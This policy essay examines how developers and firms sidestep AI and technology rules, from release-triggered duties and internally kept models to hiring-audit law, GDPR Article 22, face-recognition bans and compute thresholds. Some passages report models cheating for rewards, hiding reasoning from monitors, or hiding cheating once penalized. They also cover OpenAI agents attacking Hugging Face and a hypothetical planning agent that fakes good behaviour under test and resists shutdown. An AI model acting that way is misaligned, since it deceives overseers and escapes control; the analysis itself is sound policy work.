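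| Rule | Duties that depend on release | Duties without release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Most duties for general-purpose models | Disputed; some internal uses count as a release |
| California SB 53 | Public report on each new frontier model | Safety framework, summaries of internal risk assessments, incident reports |
| US federal framework | Government testing | None known |

The EU AI Act's duties apply once a developer places a model on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of this include offering the model through an app or a cloud service and, in some cases, using it for internal processes. Another law firm, Weil, advises that models used only internally are generally outside the Act if they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect individuals' rights.

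It is unclear how the EU AI Act applies to a company that uses a secret model to write code for its public ones. The company could say that customers never use the secret model, and a regulator could reply that the company could not have built its product without it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal models, along with the main objections. Two of these objections are that the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and that it leaves out research and testing before a model goes on the market. Neither exception clearly covers a model used for a company's everyday commercial work, and the first would be especially hard to claim because of the word "solely".

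The question became more pressing after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites this in warning companies not to assume that the Act excludes systems they keep in-house.

SB 53 is clearer because it applies from the start of training. A large developer's safety framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also submit summaries of its internal risk assessments every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, so a model that stays internal gets much less public scrutiny than a released one.

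The federal framework leaves more room for internally used models to go untested. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A model that a company never plans to release might therefore never be tested. Companies would also have to limit their own employees' access to a model during the review, which gives a company that mainly wants the model for its own research another reason not to submit it.

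### Keeping the strongest models internal

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are now debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. These sources said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Some employees think the companies should use future frontier models only internally, and others question whether to train them at all.

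Keeping a model internal makes it harder for outsiders to use it in an attack, unless they steal it. It does much less to prevent the model from acting on its own, as the Hugging Face incident showed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Release-based rules may therefore exempt the models that pose the greatest risk of loss of control.

The reasons Mills reports for keeping a model internal are about safety. Her sources worry that models cheat to earn rewards in training and that some hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Companies also have commercial reasons. An internal model can speed up their research, and competitors can't train on its answers. But a company that withholds its best model gives up revenue, and some employees fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety and release it.

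Rules that apply only when a model is released give developers another reason to withhold it, and government pressure has already delayed at least one release. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but limited it to selected partners for about two weeks at officials' request. This is good evidence of a short delay, but not of a lasting move to internal use. So far, there is only an incentive for such a move, and safety concerns better explain the current debate.

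Mills describes some people who favor a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and offer customers products built on them for science, mathematics or business. Such a model's status under the federal framework would be uncertain, since the company would never release the model itself. In the EU, the company would probably still have the full duties, because the model would be essential to a product it sells.

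## What have companies and agencies done when rules targeted particular uses of AI?

Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered models based on their size, without regard to what people would use them for. Some other AI rules apply to a particular use, such as screening job applicants or identifying suspects, however much compute went into the software. An employer can't stop hiring people to avoid such a rule, but it can give the software's output less official weight, add a person to approve the result, or switch to software that does nearly the same job in a way the rule doesn't mention.

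### Hiring in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), an employer must get a "bias audit" of the tool within the year before using it and tell candidates about the tool. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit, which compares how often the tool favors people of different races and sexes.

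The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and the department's rules define those words narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law therefore applies to an employer that bases 40% of its decision on the score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a manager's opinion, but not to one that gives each factor a third, even if both use the same software to score the same people.

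For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similarly low count of 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

An employer that publishes nothing might not use AI hiring tools, might be breaking the law, or might use a tool every day but have decided that it doesn't substantially assist anyone's discretion. Employers make that last decision themselves and don't have to report it, so outsiders can't tell which explanation applies. *Null Compliance* is named for this problem. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers had stopped using the tools because of the law, even though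 the city wasn't enforcing it.

The published audits may also give too favorable a picture. Nearly all of those in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8, the cutoff in a common rule of thumb for American discrimination cases. A tool that selects 40% of women and 50% of men has a ratio of 0.8. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6 has a strong reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool and that it needn't publish the audit.

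In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law, which showed that some of the silence was probably illegal. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city had found one. The city had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to a summary from his office reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), so employers that disclosed nothing were the least likely to get caught.

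Neither study shows how many employers changed their hiring process to escape the law, and the state's figures count only potential violations. If an employer reduces a score's official weight but its recruiters keep following the score, applicants face the same software without an audit. They may not lose much protection, however, because the law doesn't require employers to act on a disparity that an audit finds.

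### Automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Companies can still automate such decisions if the person consents, a contract makes it necessary or a law allows it, but they must then provide safeguards, usually including the chance to have a human reconsider the decision.

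The word "solely" gives a company a reason to add a nominal reviewer. Suppose an employee has 20 seconds to approve each of the software's recommendations and almost never rejects one. The company could say a person made every decision, though applicants would be no better off. European data protection authorities rejected this tactic in 2018 guidelines that require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. But an outsider can't easily tell how carefully an employee reads a file.

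A related argument reached the EU's highest court in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data and the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms. It argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because the bank had made the decision.

The court disagreed on December 7, 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German judges' description of bank behavior, in which a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court also worried about a gap in protection, since an applicant might not get an explanation from either SCHUFA or the bank. SCHUFA claimed to have decided nothing, although it knew how it had calculated the score, and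 the bank that made the decision could not explain the score.

Bird & Bird's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* notes that the duties now fall on the scoring agency as well as the lender. The ruling makes a nominal reviewer at the bank much less useful, because the court looked at what happened to people with low scores rather than whether a bank employee had signed the refusal.

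The ruling still left some room to avoid the rule. A bank that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the score, but it is uncertain whether a bank that refuses 60% of them after looking at their income and savings does too. According to National Law Review, the court also left German judges to decide whether German law contains a valid exception for credit scoring.

SCHUFA's argument is good evidence of how a company will read the word "solely", but it isn't evidence that the rule caused a shift, because German banks and credit agencies had divided the work this way for decades before the GDPR. Some companies have probably added reviewers because of Article 22, but nobody seems to have counted those companies or measured how often their reviewers change a result.

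### Police tracking without faces

At least a dozen American states limit the use of face recognition, according to Marketplace (2025), and San Francisco and Oakland almost entirely ban their police from using it. Many of these laws refer to biometric data, which generally means lasting features such as a person's face, fingerprints or way of walking.

The video company Veritone sells police a tool called Track that doesn't use faces. An officer can search for someone by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, and Track assembles a timeline of the person's movements across cameras. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police* (2025) reported that Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said the idea was to help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces".

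Steelberg's explanation is direct evidence that the bans influenced the product. But he also said that Track helps when a face is hidden or out of view, which would have been a reason to build it without any bans. It is also unclear whether police have adopted Track because of the bans. Marketplace reports that some have, but it relies on MIT Technology Review, which could not establish whether anyone was using Track where face recognition is illegal. The total of 400 customers doesn't settle the question, since many may be in places without a ban.

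Some officers also get around the bans by asking forces elsewhere to run the search for them, which in effect relocates the search (Fortune, 2025). Fortune also reports that Virginia and New Orleans have reversed their bans, so police there no longer need an exempt tool.

Track is less dangerous than face recognition in one respect, because police who use it to follow a person still have to identify that person in some other way. Face recognition can name a stranger by comparing a photograph with a database. Track also loses much of its value when someone changes clothes, though people often don't. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told MIT Technology Review that someone who wears the same coat, boots and backpack all winter has the same profile every day. He called tracking such a person over time "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

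Track may be worse in another respect, because it doesn't need a clear view of a face and so lets police search far more footage. An officer could use it to follow a protester from a march to a subway station without seeing the person's face. In May 2025 Track worked only on recorded video, but Steelberg expected to have a live version within a year.

Both technologies can point to the wrong person. Face recognition has led to wrongful arrests, and many studies have found it less accurate for people who aren't white. No comparable public tests of Track appear to exist. A description of clothing and build fits more people than a face does. If it fits one person in 1,000, it fits about 50 people in a crowd of 50,000. Officers can't search by skin tone, but Track uses it to tell people apart, so Track could have racial biases of its own.

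### Driver assistance in California

California requires companies to get a permit before testing autonomous vehicles on public roads, and to report crashes. The rules exempt driver-assistance systems, which can steer and brake but need a human to watch the road constantly. Engineers call these systems level 2, on a scale where level 5 cars can drive anywhere without a driver.

Tesla sold a feature called "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) but told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that it was level 2 driver assistance. An analysis on Robohub accepts that FSD works this way, since it needs an attentive driver, but calls the name very misleading. Uber made a similar argument in San Francisco in 2016, when it claimed that its self-driving test cars needed no permit because a person was monitoring them. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations within days. The analysis notes that Uber put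 its cars on the road to develop the technology, whereas Tesla owners were mainly using theirs to get somewhere.

In January 2022 the California DMV began to reconsider how it classified Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). If it had classified the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, even with a person driving, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). Those reports would have been public. The DMV instead took action over Tesla's advertising. In December 2025 it ruled that the names "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers and broke state law, but California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* still describes the features as driver assistance. Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading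 'autopilot' marketing terms* reported that Tesla changed its marketing and avoided having its licenses suspended.

The federal government had meanwhile filled part of the gap in crash reporting. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report serious crashes that happened while a level 2 system was in use or shortly afterwards, as well as crashes involving more automated vehicles. Its first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months:

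| Type of system | Reported crashes |
|---|---|
| Level 2 driver assistance | 392, of which 273 involved Teslas |
| Automated driving | 130 |

The kind of system that California exempted therefore accounted for three times as many reported crashes as the kind it regulated. California's reporting rule did not cover a large share of the crashes involving automation. The figures don't show that driver assistance is more dangerous per mile, because far more cars had it. They also don't show that Tesla's system was worse than Honda's or Subaru's. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they sent it data automatically, so it learned of crashes that other manufacturers could miss.

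California's rule probably had little to do with Tesla's choice of technology. FSD could not drive safely without supervision, so level 2 was an accurate description, and Tesla could earn money by selling an unfinished system. The rule did give Tesla a reason to keep that classification, because it let ordinary owners try new versions without a testing permit. The remaining danger is that drivers who trust the system too much stop watching the road. NHTSA can act on that danger whatever the system's level, because its power to order recalls covers any safety defect. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to make Autopilot better at keeping drivers attentive.

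### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act has a compute threshold for general-purpose models and a separate list of particular high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. A company that sells a system for a listed use will have to manage its risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible.

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system on the list if it does only one of these things:

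- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the text of a decision
- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing the original judgment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that an official will need

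A company decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. A system doesn't qualify if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, show how this would work in hiring:

| Hiring tool | Draft classification |
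|---|---|
| Ranks applicants, though recruiters can overrule it | High-risk |
| Searches social media and produces a shortlist | High-risk |
| Scores applicants' written or spoken answers | High-risk |
| Organizes information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt under Article 6(3) |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership | Exempt under Article 6(3) |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt under Article 6(3) |
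| Helps a candidate tailor a CV to a job | Not on the list |

New York's experience suggests that many companies will decide that the EU's rules don't apply to them. They will have more reason to than New York employers had, because the EU's duties are much heavier than a yearly audit. A vendor might, for example, sell a CV database as a tool that only organizes information, then add a search function that ranks the best matches first. The European Commission wants to judge such a system as a whole, so that a vendor can't escape the rules by splitting it into harmless-looking parts.

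When a company discloses nothing, the reason should be somewhat easier to work out in the EU than in New York, because companies that rely on the Article 6(3) exemption have to document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Paul, Weiss reports that lawmakers kept it after data protection authorities objected. A company that decides its system falls outside the list of high-risk uses doesn't have to register it.

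A nominal human reviewer would be less useful than under the GDPR. The draft guidelines state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a listed use. It can matter only as evidence that the software's own task is minor, such as preparing files. SCHUFA's argument would also fail, since the list names credit scoring and scoring a person normally counts as profiling.

The draft creates the same gap for police tracking as the American laws. It gives software that follows a fleeing suspect across cameras by "clothing colour and body outline" as an example of a system that is not high-risk, and this is very close to what Track does. Elsewhere the guidelines count height and frame as biometric identifiers when police combine them with features such as face and gait to identify someone. The difference between a body's outline and its frame is small, so a vendor would have to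 be careful, but it would know which kind of system to build to stay exempt. This is the clearest warning of a shift in Europe among the four cases, although police there would still have to obey data protection law.

The Tesla case shows that a company can describe a product one way to regulators and another way to customers. The draft guidelines address this by basing a system's purpose on its advertising and manuals as well as its terms of service. According to the European Commission, a clause that forbids high-risk uses isn't enough if the company's examples or sales materials promote them. For example, the maker of a general-purpose chatbot could not avoid the high-risk rules by banning hiring decisions in its terms if it also advertised how well the chatbot ranks CVs.

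These predictions depend on a draft that doesn't bind the courts. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy. Companies also have more time to prepare, because an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Only one had come out by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

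The delay could also affect when companies release products. The Act mostly exempts systems that are on the market before a cut-off date, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption gives a company a reason to launch a hiring tool early and leave its design alone, even if a newer version would be less biased.

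## What would happen if rules targeted particular architectures or model types?

Few binding rules name an architecture (a model's internal design). Some define the type of model they cover by its output or training data, but developers have had little time to react to them. The case for or against such rules therefore rests mostly on definitions, proposals and argument.

### Models that generate language

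The EU AI Act loosely describes a general-purpose model as one with "significant generality" that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a test that developers can apply themselves. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn a text description into images or video. The Commission chose language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and wrote that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities".

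This test depends on a model's output, so a developer who switched to a new architecture would have the same duties as long as the model still wrote text. The test is hard to design around because a chatbot must write text to attract customers. But it leaves out whole types of model. The Commission's examples of models outside the definition include ones trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess or to model weather or physical systems.

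The guidelines are not binding, and they allow a model that fails the test to count as general-purpose if it is exceptionally general. A model of an excluded type that doesn't meet this exception is also exempt from the Act's heavier duties, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models as posing systemic risk.

### Biological models

Biological models are the most worrying type that the European test leaves out. They learn from protein or DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 fills in missing parts of a protein's sequence, structure or function, so scientists can use it to design new proteins. Evo 2 does similar work with DNA. These abilities are useful in medicine but might also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen.

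The US executive order of October 2023 had a separate trigger for such models. Developers had to report to the government if they used more than 10^23 operations and "primarily biological sequence data", according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. That was a thousandth of the order's general threshold. Several models exceeded it:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the 10^23 threshold |
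|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.7 × 10^21 | 3% |
| ESM3, 7 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10^22 | 25% |
| xTrimoPGLM, 100 billion parameters | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22 times |

All five models are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and far below SB 53's threshold of 10^26. The ESM3 figures come from *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) and the supplement Hayes and colleagues published in 2025. The Evo 2 figure comes from Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*.

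Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the EU should regulate ESM3 anyway. They note that the Act lists biological sequences among the kinds of input and output that the Commission can consider when it designates a model. They want the Commission to accept that a model can be general within biology, or legislators to drop the requirement that a model be general-purpose before it can be designated. But they mistakenly attribute the largest ESM3's training compute to the smallest, which is the only version that anyone can download. The smallest version used about one-37th of 10^23 FLOP in training, so it would fail the compute test as well as the language test.

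The American threshold doesn't seem to have discouraged large biological models. EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3 in June 2024, while the order was in force. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order, so its developers had probably trained it under the order too. Two models are weak evidence, though, and the order mainly required reports.

The reporting rule covered models trained "primarily" on biological data, so developers could easily avoid it by mixing in enough other data. Epoch AI noted that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from around 10 trillion tokens, and that public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences. At ESM3's average of about 154 tokens per sequence, all 7 billion would come to about 1.1 trillion tokens, or 11% of the total. A developer could therefore train a model on all of those sequences without having to report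 it. Meta's Galactica, a language model from 2022, had already combined scientific text with protein data, so developers had reasons to mix the two before any rule existed.

A developer could also have made a purely biological model exempt by adding enough text to slightly outweigh the biological data in its training set. At the same model size, this would about double the training compute, adding about $700,000 to the cost of a 10^24 run by Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate. The added text could bring the model under the EU's definition, since the model could then generate language, but the systemic-risk duties would not apply.

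### How dangerous are they?

Experts disagree about how much these tools would help an attacker. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that their framework combines obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access into a single step. They also cite a 2025 paper by Peppin and colleagues, who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

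Hopkins says language models mainly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, while some biological models could make the worst possible pathogen worse. Because they contribute to different parts of the risk, it is hard to say whether an exempt biological model is as dangerous as a regulated language model. Hopkins thinks the government should test only a very small number of biological models.

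There is better evidence that a biological model's capabilities depend on its training data. Before releasing the small version of ESM3, its developers removed data on viruses and some other pathogens from its training set. They then measured how well its predictions of the effects of mutations correlated with laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For viral proteins, the correlation was 0.17, compared with 0.28 for an unfiltered model trained with the same compute. This was about as good as a simple table of common substitutions. For other proteins, the correlation barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. *The time window before biological AI spreads* describes a similar effect in Evo 2, whose developers left viruses that infect human cells out of the training data.

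Two models with the same architecture and compute can differ greatly in the ability that worries regulators. Removing viral data from a model's training set is not a permanent fix, since users of the first Evo model restored it through fine-tuning, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*.

Dangerous ability also doesn't require one particular design. On viral proteins, an older statistical method that doesn't use deep learning did better than even the unfiltered small ESM3. In another test, Hayes and colleagues asked models to design proteins that held certain atoms in set positions. The largest ESM3 solved 27% of the tasks, or 66% after fine-tuning. RFdiffusion, which gradually turns random noise into a protein structure, solved 48%. A rule written for protein language models wouldn't cover RFdiffusion. A compute threshold might also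 exclude it, since the largest protein language models use about 10 times as much training compute as the largest specialized tools, according to Epoch AI.

### Agents that plan far ahead

Michael Cohen and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should ban sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and control the resources needed to build them. These agents choose actions by predicting how well each will serve a goal over a long period. An agent that did this much better than people would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because being switched off would interfere with its plan. Tests might not reveal the problem, since the agent could recognize a test and behave well until it was over. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) calls Cohen and colleagues' argument compelling.

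It would be hard to define how far ahead is too far. In reinforcement learning, developers often set this with a discount factor, γ, which makes a reward t steps away worth γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The agent looks ahead by roughly this many steps:

1 / (1 − γ)

A reinforcement learning agent with discount factor γ has an effective planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99 and 1,000 when γ = 0.999. A regulator could cap the horizon at 100 steps, but a step might be one keystroke or a whole day's work. A developer could therefore comply with the cap and still have the agent plan further ahead by making each step longer.

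A model that only imitates human plans would also be exempt. It would probably be safer, because it would be less likely to resist its developers and would not plan much better than the people it copied. An agent that does one short task at a time would be exempt too. But an ordinary program could connect hundreds of these tasks into a long project, and the combination might behave much like the banned agent.

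Any of these designs might be just as useful to a criminal. A ban on agents that plan months ahead might have exempted the OpenAI agents that spent two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, while a ban on agents that plan days ahead could cover many that companies use for ordinary work.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which lets developers check it for signs of cheating or sabotage. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, urged developers to consider how their design choices affect this kind of monitoring. A government could go further and require readable reasoning.

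Developers have a commercial reason to give up reasoning in words. A model that reasons this way passes one token at a time to its next step. If it chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, each carries at most about 17 bits of information, since 2^17 is about 131,000. A model could instead pass on a list of, say, 4,000 16-bit numbers, or 64,000 bits. It would use only part of that capacity, but it might reason better or faster. However, nobody could simply read the numbers. Here the rule would be holding back a change that might happen anyway.

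A developer could satisfy such a rule with a model whose written reasoning is readable but misleading. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. If regulators punished developers whenever a model's reasoning looked bad, developers would have an incentive to train models the same way, which would make the models harder to monitor.

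### Would limits on language models favor less understood designs?

Some critics fear that strict limits on large language models would push money and talent toward designs that are harder to make safe. Researchers have spent years learning to test language models and interpret what happens inside them, and much of that knowledge might not apply to a different design. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, raised this concern in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* in 2023. She also predicted that a pause would bring a "winter" in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because researchers would lack the evidence to correct mistaken ideas.

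Under the offset formula, such a limit would do more harm than good if the new design were twice as dangerous as the language models it replaced and more than half of the prevented development moved to it. If the new design were three times as dangerous, more than a third would have to move. Nobody has good estimates of the new design's relative danger or of the share of development that would move to it.

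One reply is that the alternatives are weaker, since developers would already use a better design if they had one. The older LSTM, for example, needed 26 times as much compute as the Transformer in one comparison. If better methods cut the compute needed 3-fold a year, a design that far behind would take about three years to catch up with today's language models. At 10-fold a year, it would take about 17 months. Progress might be slower at first because few people work on such designs, or faster if the limit brought them more funding. Either way, the limit would only delay the danger.

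Some alternatives have a smaller handicap. Mamba, a design from 2023, keeps a running summary of a text, whereas a Transformer compares each word with the earlier ones. In its developers' tests, Mamba did at least as well as Transformers of the same size, up to about 3 billion parameters. If a rule covered only Transformers, developers could switch to something like Mamba and build similar models with similar dangers. A rule on all large language models would cover Mamba too and leave only more distant substitutes. Fewer developers would switch to those, but the designs they chose might be less well understood.

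Governments could also limit research. MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI and could later cover other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The paper argues that inspectors could monitor this research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a new approach might come from people nobody was monitoring. The treaty would allow safe and beneficial narrow AI, so governments would have to decide whether a model like ESM3, which is general only within biology, counts as narrow.

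The critics' argument applies mainly to strict limits, not to light duties like those in SB 53. It is strongest against a strict rule that names an architecture, because customers care about what a model can do and seldom about its internal design, so a developer could change the architecture without losing sales if the new model worked as well. Regulators might not notice the change for some time, because the leading American companies publish little about how their closed models work.

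## Which kinds of rule leave less room for exempt designs, and at what cost?

A rule leaves little room for exempt designs when developers can't avoid its trigger without giving up what makes the product valuable or dangerous. For example, a chatbot developer could avoid a rule about one architecture by switching to another, and customers might not notice, but it could not avoid a rule about systems that generate text and still sell a chatbot. Training compute is a weak trigger by this standard, because developers want to use less of it anyway. Legislators and researchers have suggested six alternatives, each of which gives up some of the advantages of a simple compute threshold.

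### What a narrow rule does well

A high compute threshold is easy to verify. It also automatically spares small developers, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out. If compliance costs each company $5 million a year, the rough figure used earlier for SB 53, a rule covering 10 companies costs them $50 million a year in total, and one covering 500 costs $2.5 billion. A start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would spend a quarter of it on compliance.

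Compute thresholds also suited a period when progress was easy to predict. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that governments could track companies' chips and energy to see which were scaling up, and could roughly estimate the next model's capability. Much of that benefit disappears when capability comes from later training or inference.

Narrow rules are also easier to pass. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators satisfied opponents of SB 53 by dropping outside audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, among other concessions. A narrow law can still produce evidence for a broader one, which Ziosi describes as the purpose of SB 53. But the evidence comes only from the developers the law covers, so the state learns little about exempt models.

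### A lower threshold for large companies

In its June Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A year earlier, the company had suggested using company size alone, with a revenue cutoff of about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The best precedent for the 10^25 FLOP threshold is the EU's, in force since August 2025.

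In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). A day later, David Sacks objected in a post that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

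Sacks's objection has some force against the compute threshold alone. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a 10^25 run cost only about $7 million, and Kumar and Manning expected about 165 models above that line by the end of 2028. But under the framework, a start-up below both size limits would be exempt whatever it trained. The objection is stronger for mid-sized companies. A software company with $600 million in AI revenue that adapted someone else's large open-weight model could count as the developer of a model above 10^25 if the law included the original developer's compute.

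Lowering the threshold mostly delays the point at which dangerous models fall below it. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls 10-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in a year. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave DeepSeek's models as an example of what SB 53 misses, citing US government tests that found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so it is already below a threshold of 10^25 as well.

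The proposal also applies only to developers that meet two conditions. The 2022 chip rule had two conditions too, and Nvidia escaped it by changing one feature. A large company can't easily become small, so developers would most likely redesign their systems to avoid meeting the compute condition.

### Rules for companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Bank regulation is the best precedent, since supervisors apply stricter rules to the largest banks, whatever products they sell. A company covered because of its research spending could not escape the rules by distilling a model, adding inference compute or cancelling a release.

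However, companies can respond to a size limit by staying small. In France, many labor rules begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found far more firms just below that size than just above it. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. Some firms may have underreported their staff instead of limiting it, which would be relabelling rather than a real change.

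AI companies are probably less likely to bunch this way. A French firm might stay at 49 employees for years without losing much. But an AI company whose research budget triples every year would go from 5% below a limit to 5% above it in about five weeks. To stay below it, the company would have to give up most of its growth. Slower-growing companies would have more reason to stay just below the limit or to move research into a separate company, so the law has to count affiliates together.

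Several small steps give companies less reason to stay below any one of them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, has three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Report on each new model at release; report serious incidents |
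| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Safety framework, yearly audit, reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

A company's size matters under this rule only after the company crosses the compute threshold, so the rule isn't entity-based. The upper tiers also require both revenue and spending, so a company that spent $5 billion of investors' money on research but sold nothing would never count as large.

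Entity-based rules fail mainly by missing small companies with dangerous models. Distillation and cheaper training make such companies more likely. Size thresholds also cover large companies whose AI is harmless, such as one that spends $1 billion a year on recommending films, unless the law limits which kinds of research count toward the threshold.

### Tests of what a model can do

A rule could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack or giving expert help with a biological weapon. Britain's 2016 ban on legal highs is a good precedent. It covers almost anything people consume for its effect on the mind, with exceptions such as alcohol and caffeine, so a seller can't get around it by altering a molecule.

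The voluntary federal framework already has a trigger of this kind, based on hacking ability. Anthropic suggests adding an ability threshold to its own proposal later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

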